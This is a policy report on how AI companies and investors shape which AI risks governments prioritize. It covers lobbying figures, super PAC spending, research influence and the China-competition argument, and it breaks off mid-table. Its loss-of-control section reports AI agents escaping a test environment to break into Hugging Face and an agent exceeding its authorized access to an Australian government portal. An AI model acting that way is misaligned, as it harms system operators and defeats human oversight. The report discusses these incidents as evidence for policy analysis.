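# How AI developers and investors influence which AI risks governments prioritize

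## The risks that compete for attention and the test for industry influence

Governments deal with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, specialist agencies and international agreements. They cannot work on every danger at once, so officials rank them, sometimes openly but more often by where they put staff, money and legal duties. Governments have generally done more about people using AI to do harm than about AI systems escaping human control.

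Some critics hold the AI industry responsible for that ranking. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know more about their models than any ministry does, and they, their suppliers and their investors spend heavily on politics. These critics say the industry has steered officials away from the risk that would cost it most to address. A nearly opposite accusation is that the leading developers encourage talk of human extinction because it brings rules that burden smaller competitors or distracts regulators from harms that AI already causes. Both are claims about cause and effect and should meet the same standard of proof.

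### Four kinds of risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital with malicious code that a model wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, calls this "malicious use". The category includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

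Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer and users and that nobody can readily correct or stop. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes the best-known case. In July 2026, AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in lasted about two and a half days, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. OpenAI said the models had been trying to solve the evaluation.

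Whether this was loss of control depends on how strictly the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that, but their evidence stops before December 2025. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November 2026 that significant losses of control were already happening. A United Nations scientific panel set its threshold in September at the point where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A government that adopts the strict definition can say there is nothing yet to regulate.

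Existential risk is the risk, from any cause, of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Examples include an AI system seizing enough infrastructure and weaponry that people could never displace it, and terrorists using an AI model to help design a pathogen that could kill everyone. Estimates of the probability are personal judgements. *Kurš kuru kontrolē*, an article on the Latvian news site Jauns.lv, reports that in September 2026 one Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

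Present harms are those AI already causes, such as fraud, privacy violations, copyright infringement and discrimination, as when a recruitment tool marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Bengio and colleagues discussed bias, privacy and copyright in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but dropped them from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leave the rest to bodies such as the UN panel. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organizations that reviewed the 2026 edition, but this is not evidence that they asked for the narrower scope.

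These categories overlap. Fraud with a cloned voice is both misuse and a present harm. If criminals steal a model and strip out its safeguards, what they do with it is misuse, but the developer also can no longer correct or withdraw the stolen copy. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent on a research task went beyond its authorized access to an Australian government portal for health statistics and opened non-public files. Nobody had told the agent to do this, so it was not misuse, but for the portal's operators it was still a break-in, and some of the remedies are the same as for any other break-in. A government can therefore address some loss of control under the heading of cybersecurity, so anyone who compares government effort on misuse and loss of control has to look at what a rule requires, not only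 its title.

Even with that allowance, governments tend to act more readily on misuse than on loss of control. They recognized both in the declaration they issued at Bletchley Park in 2023, which named misuse and "issues of control" side by side. The difference appears later, in binding duties, in budgets and in the work that the United States and the United Kingdom have given their AI testing institutes. There are exceptions. After investigating the intrusion into its portal, Australia's government published 18 recommendations on November 10, 2026, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behavior alongside stronger cybersecurity for agencies and a revision of the criminal law.

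### Who the industry is

"The AI industry" is too broad a term for discussing motives. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud providers, suppliers of hardware and tools, and trade associations as parts of the industry. Which risks each group might want governments to prioritize depends roughly on how it earns its money. The sketch below covers these commercial incentives, not the record of what particular companies have asked for and when.

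Closed-model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' parameters private and sell access. They can watch for suspicious customers and block them, so a duty to prevent misuse is manageable for them. Duties aimed at loss of control are more intrusive because they concern how a company trains its models and tests them in-house, and delays in that work may let a rival get ahead.

Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where no one is monitoring. A strict rule against misuse could make open release unlawful or too risky, so open-weight developers have reason to resist an emphasis on misuse that closed-model developers can accept.

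Chipmakers, especially Nvidia, sell to both. They gain when companies train more and larger models, and lose when governments cap computation or restrict exports, whichever risk the restriction is meant to address. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in many young companies, which fixed compliance costs burden more than they do large ones. An investor with most of its money in one frontier developer may view regulation differently. Trade associations represent members who disagree with each other, so they tend to take positions that no member objects to.

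Some companies fit several of these descriptions. Google sells access to closed models, publishes open-weight ones, designs its own chips and owns a stake in Anthropic, so its interest in any particular rule is hard to deduce by reasoning alone.

### From lobbying to capture

Lobbying is the direct attempt to persuade lawmakers or officials. Wei and colleagues group it with testimony at hearings and court filings under the broader category of advocacy. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems officials take up, rather than what they decide about them. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named it more often than any other channel. It is also hard to trace, because a risk that never reaches a committee's agenda produces no bill or vote.

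Neither is improper in itself, because officials need technical knowledge that companies have, and a company may press for something that serves the public. Regulatory capture is the narrower and more serious charge that an industry has, through its own actions, shifted regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests.

The economic theory behind the charge goes back to George Stigler of the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry as a rule acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's power to coerce in four ways: to obtain subsidies, to keep out new competitors, to hold back substitutes for its product or promote complements to it, and to fix prices. Cash subsidies are often the least attractive, because they draw in new firms that take a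 share. Stigler gave this as the reason American oil refiners preferred import quotas. Industries win such favors because the gains go to a few firms that follow the matter closely, while the costs fall on millions of voters, each of whom loses too little to study the question.

Much of this also applies to AI. Open-weight models are a substitute for paid access to closed ones, and chips are a complement to both. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Stigler to argue that new laws for new technologies tend to entrench the companies already leading a market.

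Stigler's evidence was thinner than his thesis. His main illustration was the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. He fitted an equation of this form across the states:

weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks on farms) + *c* × (average length of rail haul) + *d* × (share of roads with a good surface)

Limits on trucks were looser in states where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were longer. Trucks competed least with trains on long hauls. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks across 48 states. Stigler interpreted this pattern as evidence of competing interests, with railroads pressing for tight limits wherever trucks threatened their business.

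Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay another explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Sparsely populated states have long rail hauls because goods must travel farther, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on their emptier roads. A legislature that cared only about safety could therefore have produced the same correlation between rail hauls and truck weight limits. Stigler had better evidence from Texas and Louisiana, where the rules are hard to explain by safety: a truck could carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

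Later events also went against the broad form of the theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, where Stigler had found that regulation protected established firms. By then it had also adopted environmental and consumer rules over industry's objections. Economists revised the model so that regulators balance the demands of several groups.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) extended the theory to include corrosive capture, in which firms weaken or dismantle rules instead of acquiring them. One tool they mention is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. They suspect that firms can unite more easily behind less regulation, which lowers costs for all of them, than behind barriers to entry, which help some at the expense of others. Capture theory can therefore support both the complaint that AI companies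 block rules and the complaint that they welcome them.

They also asked for proof. They define capture as coming about "by the intent and action of the industry itself", so showing that an industry benefits is not enough. Someone who alleges capture should offer a model of the public interest that others can dispute and show that policy moved away from the public interest toward the industry's. They should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for this shift and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

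The test for industry influence is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because it would come to adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but it shows only that one interested lawyer expected capture. The same caution applies to leaked memos from AI companies.

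The test for industry influence also applies to those who allege it. Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations of regulatory capture in AI policy are sincere, because they come from companies that stand to gain from making them. Their examples include 2023 statements by Andreessen Horowitz, Yann LeCun (then at Meta) and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

### A test in three steps

Adapted to the ranking of risks, Carpenter and Moss's standard becomes a test that a claim of company influence must pass in full:

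1. The company wanted this ranking of risks.
2. It acted through an identifiable channel, such as a meeting, a donation or a draft amendment.
3. The government's ranking moved that way and would not have done so otherwise.

The test does not include a model of the public interest. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about how governments should rank its risks, but researchers can identify who changed the ranking without resolving that disagreement. A claim that passes the test establishes influence, but calling that influence capture also requires arguing that it left the public worse off.

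Evidence of a company's intent has to come from what it said or wrote at the time. The commercial incentives described above suggest where to look for that evidence, but they don't prove intent. A company that opposes every AI rule may also change which risks governments prioritize without intending to. If rules on misuse have powerful defenders in government and rules on loss of control have none, its lobbying may block only the rules on loss of control, even though the company wanted less regulation of any kind and had no view on which risk should come first.

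The last step is the hardest because several other causes could have produced the same ranking. Security agencies fought hackers and weapons programs long before chatbots existed, and a government that listens to them will put misuse first. The available evidence also favored misuse, at least until 2026. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence for cyber vulnerabilities and AI-generated media, but had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. Voters may care more about a danger when there is someone to blame. Ideology may matter too, since a party that dislikes regulating business can still want to punish criminals and hostile states.

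Some of these explanations can be checked. If officials were following the evidence, loss of control should have risen on their lists after the incidents of summer 2026, and Australia's recommendations fit that prediction. A government leaving the risk where it was while companies worked to keep it there would be better evidence of influence. A case fails the test if a company and a security agency pushed in the same direction and either push would have been enough, even though the company tried to influence the outcome. Carpenter and Moss accept that their requirement of intent may miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are more common.

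A government's agreement with a company does not show that the company influenced it. In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker publishes a paper in March urging a government to concentrate on AI-assisted cyberattacks, and in June the government opens an office to do so. But the interior ministry had asked for the office the previous autumn, after ransomware closed three hospitals, and the June plan copies its request almost word for word, so the chipmaker got what it wanted without having any effect. In a second version, the autumn request also gave the office the task of testing whether AI agents evade their operators. The chipmaker's lobbyists ask the minister in April to drop that task, the June plan omits it, and a memo in the minister's files gives their objection as the reason. The paper and the new office are the same in both versions, so a newspaper reader could not tell whether the company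 had influenced the plan without seeing the autumn request and the memo.

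## How companies reach officials: lobbying, election money and expertise

Lobbying gives companies time with the officials who decide which AI risks to prioritize. Election money can frighten lawmakers who might lose their seats, and expertise works more slowly, by shaping what officials believe about the technology. The evidence on these methods is best for the United States, where companies must disclose much of their political spending.

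### Lobbying and access

Companies that lobby the US federal government report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record that quarter. The amounts below for those three come from Infobae, and most of their subjects come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Meta's subjects come from its first-quarter filing, as described in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

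| Company | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | Subjects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | First quarter: data privacy, encryption, cross-border data flows, children's online safety, copyright, chips, AI workforce training |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Export controls, 6G networks, quantum computing, competition policy, responsible AI design |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, an executive order renaming AI "superintelligence", who pays for data centers' electricity |
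| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, AI safety oversight, antitrust protection for companies that share information |

Meta spent slightly more than the other three together. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. Its third-quarter figure was lower than the $7.1 million that Fortune (2026) reported for January to March.

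The other three companies' lobbying spending has grown much faster. Nvidia spent $4.9 million in 2025, seven times its total for 2024. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, when it began lobbying, and just over $5.1 million in total from 2023 through 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026 alone. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

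The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published a higher count in October 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier, and at about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it from 2026. But the three companies' filings for the third quarter add up to $5.79 million.

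Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia reports under a definition from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. This makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two, but it does not explain why the same three figures add up to two different totals. The size of the gap may be a better clue, because it is about $1.7 million in both quarters. For the second quarter, the figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* total about $4.4 million for the three companies, while POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. POGO may have added other reports, such as those in which outside lobbying firms declare their income from each client. Companies that follow the lobbying law's method should already include those fees in their own totals, so adding them would count some money twice. This explanation is only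 an inference from the arithmetic. Spending rose steeply on either count.

These sums don't show what the companies asked for. The filings list subjects, but as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, they don't show whether a company supported or opposed a given provision. Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls, but Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic buys them, so they may want opposite rules. OpenAI's entry on safety oversight would look the same whether its lobbyists had asked for mandatory inspections or no inspections.

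The filing's entry on cybersecurity assessments matters more for how officials rank risks, because it dates from the quarter in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lobbyists could have described that episode to officials as a security lapse or as a loss of control. An official who heard it described only as a security lapse would have had little reason to rank loss of control higher. The filing does not show which description OpenAI's lobbyists used, or whether they discussed the episode at all.

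Other industries lobby on AI too, sometimes against the developers. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. The victims of present copyright harms are therefore well organized, while no comparable industry lobbies about loss of control. The closest equivalent in the disclosures comes from a developer, Anthropic, whose lobbying subjects for the second quarter of 2026 included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

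Lobbyists can obtain a hearing and sometimes a change of wording. They often describe their work as educating Congress about a difficult technology. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in 2024 that lawmakers and lobbyists considered this approach a success because no bill to regulate AI had made progress. But most bills fail in Congress whether or not an industry campaigns against them, so the absence of a law is weak evidence that the lobbying worked.

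Access to officials probably matters more when a government decides case by case. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told the *Financial Times* that even written US policy on AI resembles letters to a single company more than rules for everyone. Access does not guarantee that a company gets the decision it wants, however. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt the release of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic spent more on lobbying that quarter than in any previous one, and its lobbyists had met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

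Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gave the same newspaper a mixed account of that quarter. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, she said the companies lost badly when they asked Congress to override state AI laws. She also attributed Washington's preference for soft signals over enforceable rules to the lobbying. The defeat is on record, but the second claim is harder to establish because the Trump administration favored light federal regulation and may have needed no persuading.

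### Election money and lawmakers' fear of losing office

Election spending can influence lawmakers whom lobbyists haven't persuaded, if they believe they could lose their seats by opposing the industry. AI investors took this method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million helping to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had been skeptical of crypto. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* quotes Doug Calidas, who lobbies for stricter AI rules, saying members of both parties "are scared they're going to replicate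 that model".

Leading the Future is the AI industry's closest copy of Fairshake. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who also fund Fairshake. According to the Los Angeles Times, Brockman and his wife had given $25 million by June 2026, and sources tied to the investors' firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had given another $100 million. OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group, but OpenAI says it is independent of the group. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, one affiliate, Think Big, spends on Democrats, another, American Mission, spends on Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI works alongside them. The network backs candidates who want one national approach to AI regulation instead of separate state laws.

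Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favor stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged $20 million to it in February 2026, and other donors have given millions anonymously. Meta separately announced plans to spend on state-level contests, with $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. Its actual spending may have differed from these budgets.

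A syndicated report on NDTV Profit gave the two congressional networks' totals after the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser's remark in POGO's analysis that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. Steinhauser runs a group that campaigns for AI safety. Both AI networks spent less than Fairshake, which spent $166 million, and Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

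On these numbers, Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but win rates are a poor measure of a group's influence. Leading the Future spread its money widely and supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who have an even chance should expect 42 victories (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5) even if its money has no effect. Measuring influence would require comparing the results with what forecasters expected before the money arrived. Fairshake's 2024 record has the same weakness. It backed winners in 52 of 61 races, but only 12 of those victories came in battlegrounds.

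Individual races can be misleading in the same way. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary for a House seat in Montana, complained to the Los Angeles Times that he could not compete with the $877,000 a Leading the Future committee had spent on ads for his opponent. But he lost by 30 points, so his opponent might well have won without the ads.

Money spent on a safe candidate can still help the donor by earning goodwill from someone who is almost certain to have a vote, which makes it more like lobbying than a threat. But that goodwill is uncertain. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

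Few of the advertisements mentioned AI. Like Fairshake before it, Leading the Future focused on issues that voters in a district already cared about. It praised Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. The Anthropic-funded side did much the same in Utah, where an advertisement for Representative Celeste Maloy quoted President Trump's praise of her. The votes of people who saw these messages therefore don't show what they thought about AI policy or which AI risks should come first. But members of Congress generally know who paid for the advertisements in their own races, so the spending can influence their positions on AI even when the advertisements don't mention it.

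The main exception was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and his past support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto executive. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and, unusually, put the RAISE Act at the center of an advertisement, but he lost.

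NDTV Profit's report calls Bores's defeat possibly Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. But the side that spent less won, and the field was crowded. Another assembly member, Micah Lasher, had polled near the top alongside Bores. It is uncertain whether Bores would have won if Leading the Future had stayed out. The campaign against him can still deter other legislators from sponsoring similar bills if they believe it worked, and a decision not to sponsor a bill leaves little trace.

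The attack on Bores also hurt its backers. It mobilized advocates of AI safety, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after an outcry among OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argued that lawmakers now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good. Candidates who have sponsored strict AI legislation can evidently still win, at least in some districts. In November, California voters elected Scott Wiener to the House with help from Public First. As a state senator, he had written SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks that much of the industry had fought. Colorado voters elected Manny Rutinel, an architect of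 that state's AI law.

The two networks publicly disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI and whether states may do it. Neither campaigned on whether misuse should take priority over loss of control. Even on the side that favors regulation, the winners have different priorities. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised rules for chatbots and more transparency. Maloy has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

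Election money could still affect the ranking of risks indirectly, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If Congress passes nothing, officials keep using their existing powers, such as the export controls they used against Fable over cybersecurity. Most duties aimed at loss of control would need new legislation, so a campaign that only stopped Congress from acting could leave misuse a higher priority than loss of control.

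### Expertise and what officials believe

Officials also learn about AI from research, advisers and the press, and little of this appears in any disclosure. In 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry exerts influence in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Ten experts mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence what researchers study and conclude, and nine mentioned information management, or control over what information reaches officials. Seven mentioned the news media, and seven mentioned the prestige of people in the industry, which can lead officials to adopt their outlook.

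The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favors some policy goals too heavily over others. The last of these comes close to a distorted ranking of risks. But the study recorded 17 people's perceptions, and the number of interviews in which a channel came up does not measure that channel's effect. The interviews identify places to look for influence without tracing any government's choice to prioritize misuse or loss of control back to a company.

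Research may be the most important of these channels over the long run. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ties between companies and universities. AI companies own much of the data and computing power that researchers need. They also pay scholars who publish under a university's name, finance doctoral students, run joint grant programs and sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms. An official who consults an apparently independent academic may therefore be hearing from someone whose work depends on a developer. Philanthropies also pay to take part in the debate, for instance by funding policy fellows in government offices.

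The effect of such money on conclusions about AI is less certain. Birhane and colleagues draw much of their evidence from tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil, industries whose products had known harms that research could be used to hide. Two of the conferences they name as sponsored by large technology companies published their own paper and the study by Wei and colleagues, so the sponsorship has not kept out criticism of the sponsors. It could still affect which subjects researchers choose, but the direction of that effect is hard to predict. Frontier developers employ many of the people who study loss of control, and their prominence in the field could draw officials' attention to that risk as easily as away from it.

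In the main part of their paper, Birhane and colleagues try to map capture systematically. They drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms from earlier research and press reports, in five categories that range from lobbying to breaches of existing law. They then marked every mechanism they found in 100 news articles, using 25 to check that the taxonomy worked and the other 75, all from Reuters, to count how often each mechanism appeared. The articles were published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France.

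They found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public discourse and what they call "elusion of law", which covers violations and contested readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. The arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. All three are arguments against regulation in general, and a government that accepted them would have no particular reason to prioritize misuse.

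The authors say they do not try to measure the extent of capture, and their method would not allow it. Journalists decide which conduct gets into the news, and summits attract statements from executives. An article reporting a chief executive's warning about red tape is evidence of an attempt to persuade, whether or not any official listened. Violating copyright may harm the public without changing a regulator's priorities. Carpenter and Moss ask for proof that policy changed and that the industry caused the change. By that standard, most of the 249 instances would count as leads to follow up.

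Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a narrower theory, known as information capture, which holds that regulated companies gain control of a rule by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments on it, and they also ask for comments before drafting anything. This leaves a public record, called a docket, of what each side submitted.

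The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 dockets about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed mass-produced letters and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand. They compared types of commenter using a statistical model that held comment length constant and allowed for differences between dockets and between organizations.

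Business commenters cited less evidence than every other group except private individuals. For a comment of typical length, the model predicts about 4 citations from a company, 7 from a trade association and between 8 and 10 from a government body, a civil society group or a university. Companies cited mostly websites, while university commenters cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did. Companies did not stand out for citing their own work. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, and 38 commenters accounted for 55% of the self-citations. Those 38 included fewer companies than civil society groups.

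Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture, in which companies gain control over AI rules by overwhelming agencies with studies. They find the result ironic because AI companies often call for "evidence-based policymaking".

Their finding does not rule out other forms of the capture thesis. Citations refer to existing sources, but the knowledge that gives frontier developers an advantage over officials is largely unpublished. If a developer writes that its own tests found no dangerous behavior, the statement may strongly influence an agency without adding to the citation count. The category of business commenters includes any company that answered a request about AI, so frontier developers are only part of it. Companies can also leave some of the work to their trade associations, which cited government and legal sources more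 often than companies did.

Comments that contain less evidence may also be more effective. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others in which businesses had a disproportionate influence on the final text of federal rules. But in Alexander Love's analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which they also cite, agencies that mentioned a comment left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies also often mentioned the comments of well-resourced groups only to reject them. Tran and colleagues could not settle the question for AI, because many of their dockets have not yet led to a regulation and they did not measure the effect of the citations.

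Politics also limits experts' influence. Tran and colleagues refer to a study of congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the scientific papers cited were used by both the Republican and Democratic sides. If officials choose evidence that suits their party, a company's research may do more to support those who already agree with the company than to persuade the rest.

Tran and colleagues sorted the evidence by type of source, so their results count a paper on bioweapons the same as a paper on biased hiring software. Like the other two studies, theirs does not measure which risks companies asked officials to prioritize, or which risks officials then prioritized. Researchers could use the same dockets to find out, because the study included only those to which an agency had responded with a report, guidance or some other document. They could label the risks stressed in the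 agency's original request, in each comment and in the agency's response, then see whose priorities the agency had moved toward.

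## The argument from competition with China

Companies that want lighter AI regulation in the United States often point to China. Their argument isn't about any particular risk, but it makes every new safety duty look more expensive. That matters most for loss of control, where most duties would be new. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in AI will have more economic and military power than its rivals.
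2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Regulation slows American developers and leaves Chinese ones alone.
4. Regulation therefore endangers American security.

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It added that state AI laws could undermine national security because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Opponents of California's SB 1047 had made much the same argument the year before.

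### How well the premises hold

The claim about national power is a forecast. President Trump endorsed it in his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), calling "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. Anthropic (2025) gave a reason to believe it, expecting that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive by late 2026 or 2027. It compared such systems to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even a few months' lead in building them might be hard to reverse.

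But a short lead in the laboratory is worth less if power depends more on how widely a country's companies and armed forces use AI. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that American leadership will depend on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on one frontier model. Events in 2026 did not settle the question. When US officials used export controls to halt Anthropic's Fable model in June, they evidently believed that a single model could matter to national security, which is a much weaker claim than that it could decide the balance of power.

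The claim that China is close behind is easier to check. In early 2025 the usual evidence was R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NetChoice (2025), a trade association for technology companies, told the White House that China had "rapidly closed the gap", but OpenAI considered R1's reasoning at best on par with that of several American models. By 2026 the example was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* calls Kimi K3 the world's leading open-weight model but also reports that the Commerce Department considers the United States still ahead. Both can be true, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models are not open-weight.

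A shrinking gap is also weaker evidence against regulation than it seems. Congress passed no general AI safety law between the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, so federal safety rules did not cause any gains China made in that period.

The premise that regulation slows American developers had the least evidence behind it. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures, but these were proposals, and it did not estimate how long any of them would delay a model. The delays that companies did quantify came from procurement and permits rather than safety law. OpenAI reported that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under the commercial standard, and that a new power transmission line could take ten years or more. Google told the White House that energy supply was the core constraint on AI infrastructure in the near term.

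Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion fails when safety rules cost little time. It also overlooks rules that protect the lead. Anthropic warned that the theft of a single frontier model could give an adversary what export controls were meant to deny it. Suppose such a theft would erase the American lead completely. Then

expected lead = (1 − *p*) × (*L* − *d*)

where *L* is the current lead in months, *d* is the delay that a rule causes and *p* is the chance of theft. With a lead of eight months and a 25% chance of theft, the expected lead is six months. A security rule that costs two weeks but cuts the chance of theft to 10% raises it to 6.75 months. A rule that costs six months and does nothing about theft lowers it to a month and a half. The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument has to be made rule by rule.

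The argument from competition with China affects how officials rank risks. Rules meant to prevent loss of control are more likely to delay a model than rules that require customer screening. Officials who worry mainly about speed will therefore find some of the loss-of-control rules harder to accept, even if nobody has told them that misuse is the greater danger.

### What companies asked for in 2025

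In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan and received 10,068. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that Meta, unlike its peers, had not publicized its proposals. Meta did give its submission to the technology newsletter Platformer, and the entries for Meta below come from the quotations in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The entries for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) come from its own summary, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. The rest come from the submissions of OpenAI and Anthropic and from Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025).

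| Company | China | Misuse | Loss of control | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
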